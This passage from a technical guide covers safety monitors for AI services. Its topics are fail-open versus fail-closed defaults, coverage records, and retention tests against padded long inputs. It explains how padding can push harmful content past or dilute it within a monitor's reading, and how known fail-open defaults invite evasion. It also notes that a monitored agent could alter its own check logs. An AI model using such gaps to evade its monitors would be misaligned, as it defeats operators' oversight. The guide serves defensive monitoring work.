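A piece of an answer can also look harmless without the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues compared separate classifiers for prompts and answers with a single classifier that reads each part of the answer together with the whole conversation. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the separate classifiers, and two in 226,000 against the single one. At the rate for the separate classifiers, they would have found about four in the second test, so the difference could be chance. The single classifier also used 50% more compute. Still, including the prompt is sensible whenever it fits, because some answers can't be understood without it.

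### Choosing a method

A reasonable starting point for most services is to flag the content if the monitor flags any chunk, then have a stronger monitor check the flagged chunk. The table lists what to add for each type of content.

| Content | Where to cut | What to send with each chunk | How to find harm spread across chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Between paragraphs or sections | Overlap as long as the longest passage to keep whole | Judge chunk summaries together, or read the whole document with a long-context model |
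| Conversation | Between messages, keeping each question with its answer | The last few messages | Judge summaries of the whole conversation, and of the user's other conversations |
| Agent transcript | Between steps, keeping each action with its result | The agent's task and notes on earlier steps | Check repeatedly during the session and judge summaries afterwards |
| Streamed answer | About every 200 tokens | The user's prompt and the end of the previous chunk | Check the finished answer once as a whole |

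## Deciding what happens when content was not fully checked

Checking the report in the running case takes 14 calls to the guard model, and any of them can fail. If 13 calls return "safe" and one returns no result, the software still has to handle the report somehow. A system that fails open lets content through when the check did not finish or did not cover everything, while one that fails closed blocks or holds it. If the operator doesn't choose between them, the system uses the default set by the software's developers.

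### How gaps arise and what an operator can do

An input can exceed the monitor's limit, or software can silently cut it to fit. A check can time out, or the whole monitoring service can go down. The monitor can return a reply that the software can't parse. A streamed answer can reach the user before the check finishes.

The operator can let the content through, block it, hold it for a human reviewer, or let the agent continue with fewer permissions. For example, the agent might still be able to read files but not send email.

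| Event | Let through | Block | Hold for review | Fewer permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input over the limit | Unread part goes through every time | Harmless long documents fail too | Reviewer has to read the unread part | Assistant uses only the part the monitor read |
| Timeout | Slow inputs, often the longest, go unchecked | User can try again | Turns a delay of seconds into hours | Assistant answers but can't use tools |
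| Outage | All traffic goes unchecked | Service stops for everyone | Queue outgrows the reviewers | Reduced service keeps running |
| Unparseable verdict | Content that confuses the monitor gets through | Some harmless content fails | Practical while such replies are rare | Agent pauses before its next risky step |
| Stream released early | User may read all of it | Stops only the rest of the answer | Too late for the part already shown | User can read the text, but no software acts on it |

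The table omits silent truncation because an operator can't respond to a gap nobody has noticed. Partly checked content goes through until someone compares the number of tokens sent with the number processed. Once the truncation is detected, the case counts as an input over the limit.

Holding content works only for small gaps. On the service with 100,000 messages a day, a one-hour outage leaves about 4,200 messages unchecked, and reviewing them at two minutes each would take 140 hours.

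The system should retry failed calls before using any of these responses. If 1% of calls fail at random, one retry per failed call cuts the share of 14-call reports with a gap from about 13% to 0.14%. Retries don't help during an outage. If the monitor always gives the same reply to the same input, retrying after an unparseable reply can help only if the input changes, for example by using a different chunk length.

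### Fail-safe defaults

The preference for blocking comes from early work on computer security. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) set out eight design principles. Under one of them, "fail-safe defaults", a system refuses access unless it has found a reason to permit it. They credit this principle to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser.

They argue that a faulty mechanism for granting permission tends to refuse people who should have access, which someone soon notices. If the mechanism instead looks for reasons to refuse, a fault tends to let people in, which can go unnoticed in normal use. Most safety monitors look for reasons to refuse, so their failures tend to go unnoticed. Failing closed partly corrects this, because content then needs a completed check to get through, but a completed check still passes anything the monitor doesn't recognise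 as harmful.

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) describes a monitor that follows the principle more closely. Under its "default-deny" approach, an AI agent may do only what its design documents permit, so a human resources assistant can't return a link to election news. GPT-4o, the best of the three models tested as the monitor, correctly classified 73% of that assistant's test inputs and 71% of its outputs. Because more than a quarter of its decisions were wrong, people would need to review many of them.

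### Two older systems that offer a choice

AWS WAF, a firewall for websites from Amazon's cloud business, reads only the beginning of a large request. Depending on the service behind it, the default limit for the body of a request is 8 KB or 16 KB, and operators can raise the larger limit to 64 KB. If the firewall allows a request, AWS forwards all of it, including the part that the firewall never read. A rule that inspects the body therefore has a setting for oversized requests:

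- "Continue" inspects the part within the limit.
- "Match" treats the request as matching the rule, without inspecting it.
- "No match" treats the request as not matching, and moves on to the next rule.

AWS gives the example of a rule that looks for attack code in a 9,000-byte body when the inspection limit is 8,192 bytes. The "Continue" setting leaves the last 808 bytes unread. The "Match" setting blocks the request if the rule's action is to block, but lets it through if the action is to allow. An operator has to check both the setting and the action to know whether the rule fails open.

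The firewall's web console makes operators choose one of the three. Outside the console, the default is "Continue", which fails open for the unread part. AWS advises operators to block oversized requests, with explicit exceptions for those a service needs. It also suggests putting a size rule ahead of any rules managed by someone else, since those may treat oversized requests differently. A length check in front of a safety monitor would similarly protect an operator from a vendor's handling of long input.

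Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, can have an outside program, called an admission webhook, approve or alter each change before it takes effect. If the webhook doesn't answer properly, Kubernetes rejects the change when the webhook's failurePolicy setting is "Fail" and admits it when the setting is "Ignore". The default is "Fail", according to Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices*. The default time limit is 10 seconds, and Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* encourages a shorter one.

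An add-on's default can differ from its platform's. *Admission Webhooks*, the guide for version 2.14 of the Kubernetes add-on KEDA, lists "Ignore" as the default. An operator who knew only the Kubernetes default would expect the opposite.

Kubernetes recommends "Ignore" for webhooks that modify a requested change, provided that another check then validates the result. The service keeps running if the webhook is down, and the later check still enforces the rules. An AI operator could likewise let a prompt through when the program that removes personal data from it fails, as long as a fail-closed monitor checks the prompt afterwards.

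The guide also warns that if two webhooks must approve each other's restart and both go down, neither can start. A fail-closed monitor could cause a similar deadlock if it had to approve the actions of the AI agent that repairs it. Kubernetes operators avoid this by exempting the webhook's own components from its checks, and a monitor's operator needs a similar exemption, preferably one that only named staff can use.

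### Defaults in AI moderation software

Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosting service for OpenAI's models, fails open. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a request still completes without filtering if the content filter is down or too slow. The response has the usual success code, and in Microsoft's example the answer also appears to have ended normally. Only an error entry among the filter results shows that the filter didn't run. Microsoft tells developers to check for this entry, and an application can fail closed by withholding any answer that has it.

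MuleSoft's gateway, software that sits between an application and a model, can also send prompts and answers to Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, but it has the opposite default. If the check fails or takes longer than five seconds, the gateway rejects the request unless the operator has turned on "Fail Open". API7's gateway has a similar switch, and API7 advises turning fail-open off when strict enforcement matters more than availability.

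MuleSoft states that streamed responses skip the moderation check. The "Fail Open" switch covers only checks that the gateway attempts, so if an operator leaves it off and streams responses, the gateway fails closed on prompts but does not check the responses.

Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails holds streamed text back by default, unlike NVIDIA's streaming software. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes this synchronous mode, in which the service collects one or more pieces of an answer and checks them before the user sees them. This adds some delay.

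Some tools reject input that is too long. The *Input Length Limit Guardrail* for Drupal, a widely used website system, blocks messages of more than 5,000 characters and shows the user the message's length and the limit. This is more helpful than a bare refusal because the user learns that the message was too long and can shorten it. By default, though, the guardrail counts only the latest message, so a long conversation made of short messages would pass and could still overfill a monitor that reads the whole conversation.

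Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library fails closed when it can't parse a reply from OpenAI's guard model. According to the *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard* page of its documentation, the library labels the content invalid and sets a separate marker, "parse_failure". An application should read the marker as well as the result. Otherwise it may tell a user that they broke a rule when the monitor never reached a verdict.

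### How a missing verdict changes the score

Published test results can hide the effect of unparseable replies. In the long-input tests by Chen and colleagues, 39.71% of WildGuard's replies to inputs of 32,768 words were unparseable. Each one counted as a miss if the item was harmful and as a false alarm if it was harmless. But a working system has no labels showing which items are harmful, so it has to treat every missing verdict the same way.

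The published figures allow a rough correction. At each length, the test has 2,200 harmful and 1,600 harmless items, so about 1,509 of WildGuard's replies at the longest length were unparseable. WildGuard caught two harmful items and had 689 false alarms. So at most 689 of the unparseable replies were to harmless items, and at least 820 were to harmful ones.

| Treatment of a missing verdict | Recall | False positive rate |
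|---|---:|---:|
| As an error (published) | 0.09% | 43% |
| As "safe" (fail-open) | 0.09% | 0–43% |
| As "unsafe" (fail-closed) | 37–69% | 43% |

The published score combines the recall of a fail-open system with the false positive rate of a fail-closed one. WildGuard's true recall in a fail-closed system is probably near 37%, because a model whose own verdicts flagged only two harmful items is unlikely to have flagged many harmless ones that way. Failing closed makes WildGuard's recall look respectable at this length, but its verdicts remain useless, and a system that blocks 37% of harmful items and 43% of harmless ones isn't separating the two.

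The correction matters more for a guard that still works. gpt-oss-safeguard gave no usable verdict for 6.5% of the longest inputs. Its published recall is 69%, but recall could be as high as 80% in a fail-closed system, which blocks any input without a usable verdict, depending on how many of those inputs were harmful.

The largest difference comes from a set of hostile long prompts on which the guard model YuFeng-XGuard had a recall of 10.62%. Chen and colleagues found that 88.1% of its replies were unparseable, because example dialogues in the prompts had disrupted its output. Every prompt in the set was harmful, so treating a missing verdict as a violation would have raised recall to almost 99%. For the same reason, the result can't show how many false alarms that rule would cause. It does show that unparseable replies can be concentrated in harmful content, which is a good reason not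 to treat them as "safe". When testing a monitor, the operator should report missing verdicts as a separate count and calculate recall and the false positive rate under the rule the live system will use.

### The break-even rule

An operator can compare blocking with letting through by their expected costs. Let p be the chance that the unchecked content is harmful, H the harm it does if it gets through, and B the cost of blocking something harmless. Blocking is the better choice when

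p × H > (1 − p) × B

Suppose B is 5 and p is 0.1%, the share of harmful messages on the service described earlier. If H is 10,000, the expected loss is 10 from letting the content through and about 5 from blocking it, so the operator should block it. If H is 1,000, the expected loss from letting it through falls to 1, so the operator should let it through.

The two choices have the same expected loss when p equals B / (H + B). This is about 0.05% for the larger H and 0.5% for the smaller one. Few operators can estimate H to within a factor of ten, but operators can usually rank the harms they check for, so a system can fail closed when checking for help with weapons and fail open when checking for spam.

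The same comparison applies to holding content for review and to reducing the agent's permissions. If a review costs 2 and reviewers are always right, holding the content costs less than blocking it or letting it through at the larger H, but letting it through still costs less at the smaller H. Reducing permissions lowers H. Suppose H is 10,000 for an agent that can send data outside the company and 1,000 for the same agent without that permission. Withholding the permission until the check finishes cuts the expected harm from 10 to 1. If the lost function costs 2, the total is 3, which is less than the cost of blocking.

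A partial check also lowers p. In the running case, suppose one chunk in the middle of the report goes unread, about 7% of the text, and the monitor catches 95% of harmful passages in the chunks it reads. If 0.1% of reports contain one harmful passage, the chance that this report contains one after 13 clean verdicts is about 0.012%. Even with H at 10,000, the expected loss from letting it through is only 1.2. This calculation holds only if the gap is accidental, and so equally likely to fall anywhere in the report.

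### Why p rises when people know the default

People who want to get harmful content through a system have a reason to put it where the system doesn't check. If the system fails open by default and they learn this, the unchecked content is no longer a random sample of traffic.

A few more harmful messages among the unchecked ones can reverse the decision. Suppose 1% of the service's 100,000 daily messages go unchecked. If those 1,000 messages were a random sample, about one would be harmful. If five more of the day's 100 harmful messages go unchecked, p rises to 0.6%. The expected loss from letting an unchecked message through is then about 6 even when H is 1,000, so the operator should now block it.

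A measured value of p can also be too low. Under a fail-closed rule, nobody gains by getting a message into the unchecked group, so a sample of blocked messages may be almost entirely harmless. If an operator relaxed the rule on that evidence, people would then have a reason to send harmful messages in ways that avoid the check. The estimate of p should therefore include a margin for deliberate use of the gap, especially when users can cause it themselves, as they can with a long input. An outage that nobody outside the company can trigger or predict needs a smaller margin.

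It also makes sense to estimate p separately for each kind of gap. Operators who fail open can run the missed checks later on a sample of the content and count the violations.

### The case against blocking

A fail-closed monitor gives anyone who can overload it a way to shut down the service behind it. Saltzer and Schroeder count denying people the use of a system as a security violation, alongside the unauthorised release and modification of information. The break-even rule understates the damage if B is the cost of one refused message. Refusing 4,200 messages in an hour may cost far more than 4,200 times B, because some customers will leave.

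Users may also bypass the monitor. If the assistant refuses an employee's 100-page report, the employee can paste it into a chatbot that the company doesn't monitor. A system that often refuses harmless work without explaining why violates another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, that protection should be easy enough to use that people apply it routinely.

Refusal isn't always the safe outcome. Massacci argues in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security* that the traditional reading of the principle may no longer be sufficient when computers control cars and planes. A chatbot that goes silent when someone writes about suicide may do more harm than one that answers without a check. Stopping an agent halfway through changing a database may leave the data worse off than letting it finish.

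*A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* gives the example of an emergency exit, which keeps outsiders out but lets people inside leave in an emergency. Operators can make a similar compromise by failing closed on an agent's payments and outgoing messages but failing open on a user's request for help, perhaps with a fixed reply that gives a crisis line's number.

A backup monitor reduces the risk of letting messages through when the main monitor is down. Suppose the backup is a small trained classifier on separate servers that catches 80% of harmful messages. Among the messages it clears, p falls from 0.1% to about 0.02%. With H at 10,000, the expected loss from letting one through is 2, which is less than the loss from blocking it. The separate servers are essential because a backup that shares a network or a provider with the main monitor may fail at the same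 time. Limits on how much each user can send make it harder for one person to overload either monitor.

### The coverage record

Whatever the default, each check should leave a record that lets someone work out later what the monitor read. The table shows a record for the running case's report after one call timed out twice.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tokens received | 40,000 |
| Tokens read | 37,316 (positions 1–23,272 and 25,957–40,000) |
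| Longest call | 4,096 tokens, within the usable length |
| Rules version | Version 7, 500 tokens |
| Reason for the gap | Call 9 timed out, as did the retry |
| Verdict on the part read | No violation |
| Action | Held for review |

The operator's software should count the tokens in the content before anything can shorten the content, then add the number of tokens in the rules. If the model's server returns a lower input count than this total, the input was silently truncated.

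Counting tokens in overlaps twice can hide a gap in coverage. In this example, the 13 successful calls covered 93.3% of the content. They processed 39,516 tokens in total, which would be 98.8% coverage without repeats, but the monitor read many of those tokens twice. The only reliable way to calculate coverage is to record the positions each call read.

A monitor can also read tokens without covering them. If a monitor with a large context window but a usable length of 4,096 tokens read the whole report in one call, the record would show that it received and read all 40,000 tokens. None of them would count as covered, because the operator has no evidence that the verdict is reliable at that length. Recording the length of the longest call lets the operator detect this.

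The rules version shows which policy produced the verdict, so the operator can find everything that a faulty version cleared. The reason for the gap distinguishes a user's long document from an outage on the operator's side, since the two need different repairs and different messages to the user. An operator should also set an alert on the share of content with gaps, because failures in a fail-open system can otherwise go unnoticed, which is the weakness that worried Saltzer and Schroeder.

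They also discuss when a reliable record of a breach can replace stronger protection. A record is enough if the damage is reversible. For example, a commander who learns that an enemy has seen a plan can make a new one. Similarly, a service can let public posts through without a full check if it can take them down an hour later, but not instructions for a weapon, which a reader can copy at once. They warn that a clever attacker can erase records stored inside the system. A monitored agent should therefore have no permission to change the log of its own checks.

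## Testing the monitor against padded input

A coverage record shows which tokens a monitor read, but a monitor can read every token and still clear content it would have flagged in a shorter text. Padding (harmless text that lengthens an input) can push harmful content past the point where the monitor stops reading. It can also reduce that content to a small share of what the monitor reads, or separate parts that are harmful only together.

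### Long inputs in ordinary use

A long input is not in itself evidence of bad intent. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) logged about eight months of everyday work by 43 developers who used coding agents. At a typical step, the model read about 119,000 tokens of history and 875 new ones. If a monitor reread the whole session at each step, the new material would typically make up less than 1% of its input, even though nobody had tried to hide anything.

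Typical prompt length depends heavily on the use. *State of AI* (2026) reports that the average prompt on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, grew from about 1,500 tokens to more than 6,000. Programming requests drove most of the growth and routinely exceed 20,000 tokens, while prompts for other uses stayed fairly short.

### The retention test

Adding harmless text to a flagged item should not cause the monitor to clear it. A tester can check this with what Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call an invariance test. The tester changes an input in a way that leaves the right answer the same, then checks whether the model's answer also stays the same. They tested five models that judge whether a tweet is positive or negative. Adding irrelevant web addresses and account names changed the models' answers on 7.4% to 24.8% of tweets,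 depending on the model.

For a safety monitor, the result to report is retention, the share of flagged items that the monitor still flags after lengthening:

retention = items flagged both alone and lengthened / items flagged alone

A change in recall can understate how many flags a monitor loses when items are lengthened. Suppose a monitor flags 180 of 200 harmful items alone and 170 after lengthening. Recall falls from 90% to 85%, a net loss of 10 flags. But if 10 of the 170 are items that the monitor missed the first time, it has lost 20 of its original 180 flags, so its retention, the share of original flags it keeps, is 89%. Chen and colleagues used different items at each length, so their results show how recall changes but can't be used to calculate retention.

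The test should use only items that people have labelled harmful, because losing a false alarm is an improvement. It also needs three controls:

- Run the unlengthened items a second time. Some flags may disappear by chance, and only losses beyond that rate are due to the added text.
- Run the added text without the harmful item. If the monitor flags it, the monitor may appear to retain an item that it has actually stopped detecting. When Xu built long sessions for testing monitors, an automatic check found two pieces of filler that accidentally contained values from the test itself.
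- Have a person read a sample of the lengthened items. Added text that presents a passage as a quotation, for instance, may change the correct verdict.

A monitor that flags everything has perfect retention, so harmless items need testing at the same lengths.

The operator should run the test on the complete system, including any software that shortens or splits the input. A test of the model alone can't reveal that the software dropped the end of a document. Items that are harmful only when two separate passages are read together need their own test set, and the results should be reported by the distance between the passages.

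### The effect of the surrounding text

Most of the long-input tests described so far used English Wikipedia as the harmless text. Chen and colleagues repeated the test on six guard models with real chatbot conversations, computer code and Chinese Wikipedia, using the same 800 items with each. The table shows average recall. The first row is calculated from the same six guards' results on the main test, which had many more items.

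| Surrounding text | Recall at 256 words | Recall at 32,768 words | Change in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English Wikipedia | 78.6% | 28.8% | −49.8 |
| Conversation | 68.7% | 27.3% | −41.3 |
| Code | 83.7% | 49.0% | −34.7 |
| Chinese Wikipedia | 71.7% | 38.7% | −33.0 |

Recall fell steeply with every kind of text, not just encyclopedia articles. Even at 256 words, the guards' recall on the same harmful items was 15 points higher in code than in conversation, and at 32,768 words it was 22 points higher. An operator of a chat service who tested only with code would greatly overestimate the guards' recall.

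The smaller differences in the table, such as the gap between the declines for code and Chinese text, could easily be due to chance. The 800 items cover eight lengths and half are harmful, which leaves about 50 harmful items at each length.

Chen and colleagues also compared Wikipedia passages on the same subject as the harmful item with passages chosen at random. This design was stronger because each pair of inputs had the same item, length and position. At every length, random passages lowered recall by 1.73 to 4.45 points more than related ones, and the effect was two to three times as large for chatbot answers as for users' prompts. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard was the only exception among the 15 configurations.

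They suggest that text on the same subject keeps the guard sensitive to the risk, though they did not test this. The effect is small compared with the 50 points that guards lose as inputs get longer, so an operator gains more from matching the test text to real traffic than from adjusting its subject. *AprielGuard* uses long test inputs built from realistic material such as conversation threads and incident summaries.

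### How many items to test

A perfect score on a few items doesn't show that the monitor's loss rate is low. If the monitor loses each flag with probability p, the chance that it loses none in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest loss rate still plausible at 95% confidence. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet* (2010) explains that this rate is close to 3/n. If the monitor loses no flags in 300 trials, its loss rate is therefore probably below about 1%.

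Doctors use the same rule for complications they have not yet seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) recommends it to surgeons for samples of more than 30. A University of York guide uses a stricter value of 0.025 instead of 0.05, which raises the bound for 300 trials to 1.2%.

With 50 items, the upper bound on the loss rate is about 6% even if the monitor loses none. The trials must also be independent, so 300 padded versions of ten items do not count as 300 independent trials.

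Most operators will have to accept some losses. An operator needs 59 flagged items to show at 95% confidence that retention is at least 95%, provided the monitor loses none. If it loses one, the operator needs 93, and a test with 200 flagged items can allow four losses. These numbers apply to each combination of length, position and surrounding text, because a test can be large overall and still include too few items for the combination that matters.

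### An acceptance table

The table gives invented results for the running case's guard model, which has 500 tokens of rules and reads at most 3,084 tokens of content per call. The operator chose 200 harmful items that the model flags when they appear alone, and placed each in reports, conversations and code. Each cell shows how many of the 200 the model still flagged. The pass mark is 196.

| Content length | Surrounding text | Start | Middle | End |
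|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,500 | Reports | 200 | 199 | 200 |
| 1,500 | Conversation | 199 | 198 | 199 |
| 1,500 | Code | 200 | 199 | 200 |
| 3,084 | Reports | 199 | 197 | 199 |
| 3,084 | Conversation | 198 | **171** | 197 |
| 3,084 | Code | 199 | 198 | 200 |

In the middle of long conversations, the monitor lost 29 of its 200 flags, and retention was 85.5%, below the required 95%. The averages don't reveal this failure because they are all above 95%. Overall retention is 98.7%, and average retention is 97.7% at the longer length, 96.8% in the middle position and 96.8% in conversation. Ribeiro and colleagues similarly report a failure rate for each test because a single overall figure makes it hard to see where a model fails.

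The monitor passed with reports and code at both lengths, but with conversation only at 1,500 tokens. The operator could still use it by cutting conversations into chunks of that length. A conversation of 40,000 tokens would then take 31 calls instead of 14, and the monitor would read 61,500 tokens instead of 49,600.

Testing many cells also produces some failures by chance. A monitor whose true retention was 99% in every cell would fail any one cell about 5% of the time. If the cells were independent, it would fail at least one of the 18 about 62% of the time. These failures would nearly always be narrow, with five or six losses rather than 29. After a narrow failure, the operator can test that cell again with 400 new flagged items and accept up to 12 losses.

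### Defences with experimental support

Having the guard read the input a second time, in chunks, is the method with the best evidence. In the main test by Chen and colleagues, as the input grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the six guards' average F1 fell by 5.6 points with this second reading, compared with 42.5 points without it.

Chunk size limits how much padding can dilute harmful content. A 200-token paragraph makes up about 6.5% of a 3,084-token chunk, whether the document has 40,000 tokens or 400,000. Chunking does not help the monitor detect harm whose parts fall in different chunks.

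The drawbacks are up to three times as many tokens and, usually, more false alarms. The false positive rate rose by 12.5 percentage points in the main test and by 5.2 points on one collection of lengthened chatbot answers, but it fell by about one point on another.

An operator who can modify the monitor may be able to reduce its weakness to padding. The activation probe that Kramár and colleagues trained on long inputs had an error rate of 2.38%, but training it was expensive, largely because the data no longer fitted in the processors' memory. A better probe design, found with Google's automated search system AlphaEvolve, had an error rate of 2.53% after training only on short inputs. Finding such a design mostly takes research effort, and the result applies to probes for cyberattack requests, not to guard models that read a policy.

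### Defences that rest on reasoning

The main model should receive exactly the text that the monitor checked. MITRE's *CWE-367*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes programs that check something but use it only after it has changed. An assistant has this weakness if it downloads a web page again after the monitor has approved an earlier copy. It has a similar problem if the monitor reads a shortened document and the main model reads the full one.

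No experiment described here measures how much this defence helps a safety monitor, but the argument for it is very strong for text the monitor hasn't read, because a model can't act on text it never receives. The operator has to store one final copy of the checked text and make every later step use it. The defence also limits what users can do, since an assistant that receives only the checked part of a report can't summarise the rest.

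Removing empty text and exact repetition raises the harmful passage's share of the input and saves tokens. This cleaning should come before the check, because filtering can create new problems. MITRE's *CWE-182* describes how it can turn data into something unsafe. The Java coding rule *IDS11-J. Perform any string modifications before validation*, from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, requires programs to make all changes before validation. The operator should therefore clean the input once, check the cleaned copy and give that same copy to the main model.

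Cleaning can damage legitimate content. Spacing matters in some computer code and in tables, and a repeated line in an error log may be what the user is asking about. Chen and colleagues found an improvement when they hid all the text around the harmful passage, which is the closest experimental evidence for cleaning, but they knew where the passage was. Cleaning would leave nearly all of the articles, conversations and code in their tests unchanged, so it would probably help much less.

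Length caps limit both dilution and the number of calls. Chen and colleagues' results show why shorter inputs are safer, but their study did not test caps. A cap should depend on the use. A cap of 10,000 tokens might be generous for customer service questions, but it would stop most of the coding steps that Zhu and colleagues recorded. The operator can set each cap from its own logs. If 0.5% of 100,000 daily messages exceed a cap, the operator will need to handle 500 messages a day another way, such as by splitting them or sending them to human reviewers. The cap should count the whole conversation, not just the latest message.

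Closer review of unusually long inputs is the most labour-intensive of these defences if people do the reading. At 250 words a minute, a reviewer needs two hours for the 40,000-token report. It is more practical to have a stronger monitor read such inputs and show people only the highest-scoring chunks. "Unusual" should mean unusual for that kind of use, since otherwise the extra scrutiny would fall mainly on programmers. The operator should also review a random sample of ordinary inputs to learn whether unusually long inputs are harmful more often.

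### When to repeat the test

The operator should repeat the retention test after any change to the rules, the model, the tokenizer or the context window:

- New rules can change the verdicts directly, and longer ones leave less room for content.
- A new model may lose flags in different places. In Xu's experiment, scores on short sessions did not predict which models would fail on long ones.
- A new tokenizer changes how much text fits in a chunk and where the boundaries fall.
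- A new window can change where the software cuts or splits an input, even if the model is the same.

When the service gains a new use, such as when a chatbot starts accepting code, the operator should also add a new kind of surrounding text to the test. If a provider can update a hosted model without changing its name, running a small fixed set of test items every week may reveal an update.

The 3,600 lengthened inputs in the acceptance table come to about 10 million tokens, including the rules. Running them would cost about $100 even at GPT-6 Astra's standard rate, and far less with a small guard model. After a minor edit to the rules, the operator can test the weakest cells first and stop if they fail. The operator needs to rerun the whole table after changing the model, because different cells may now be the weakest.
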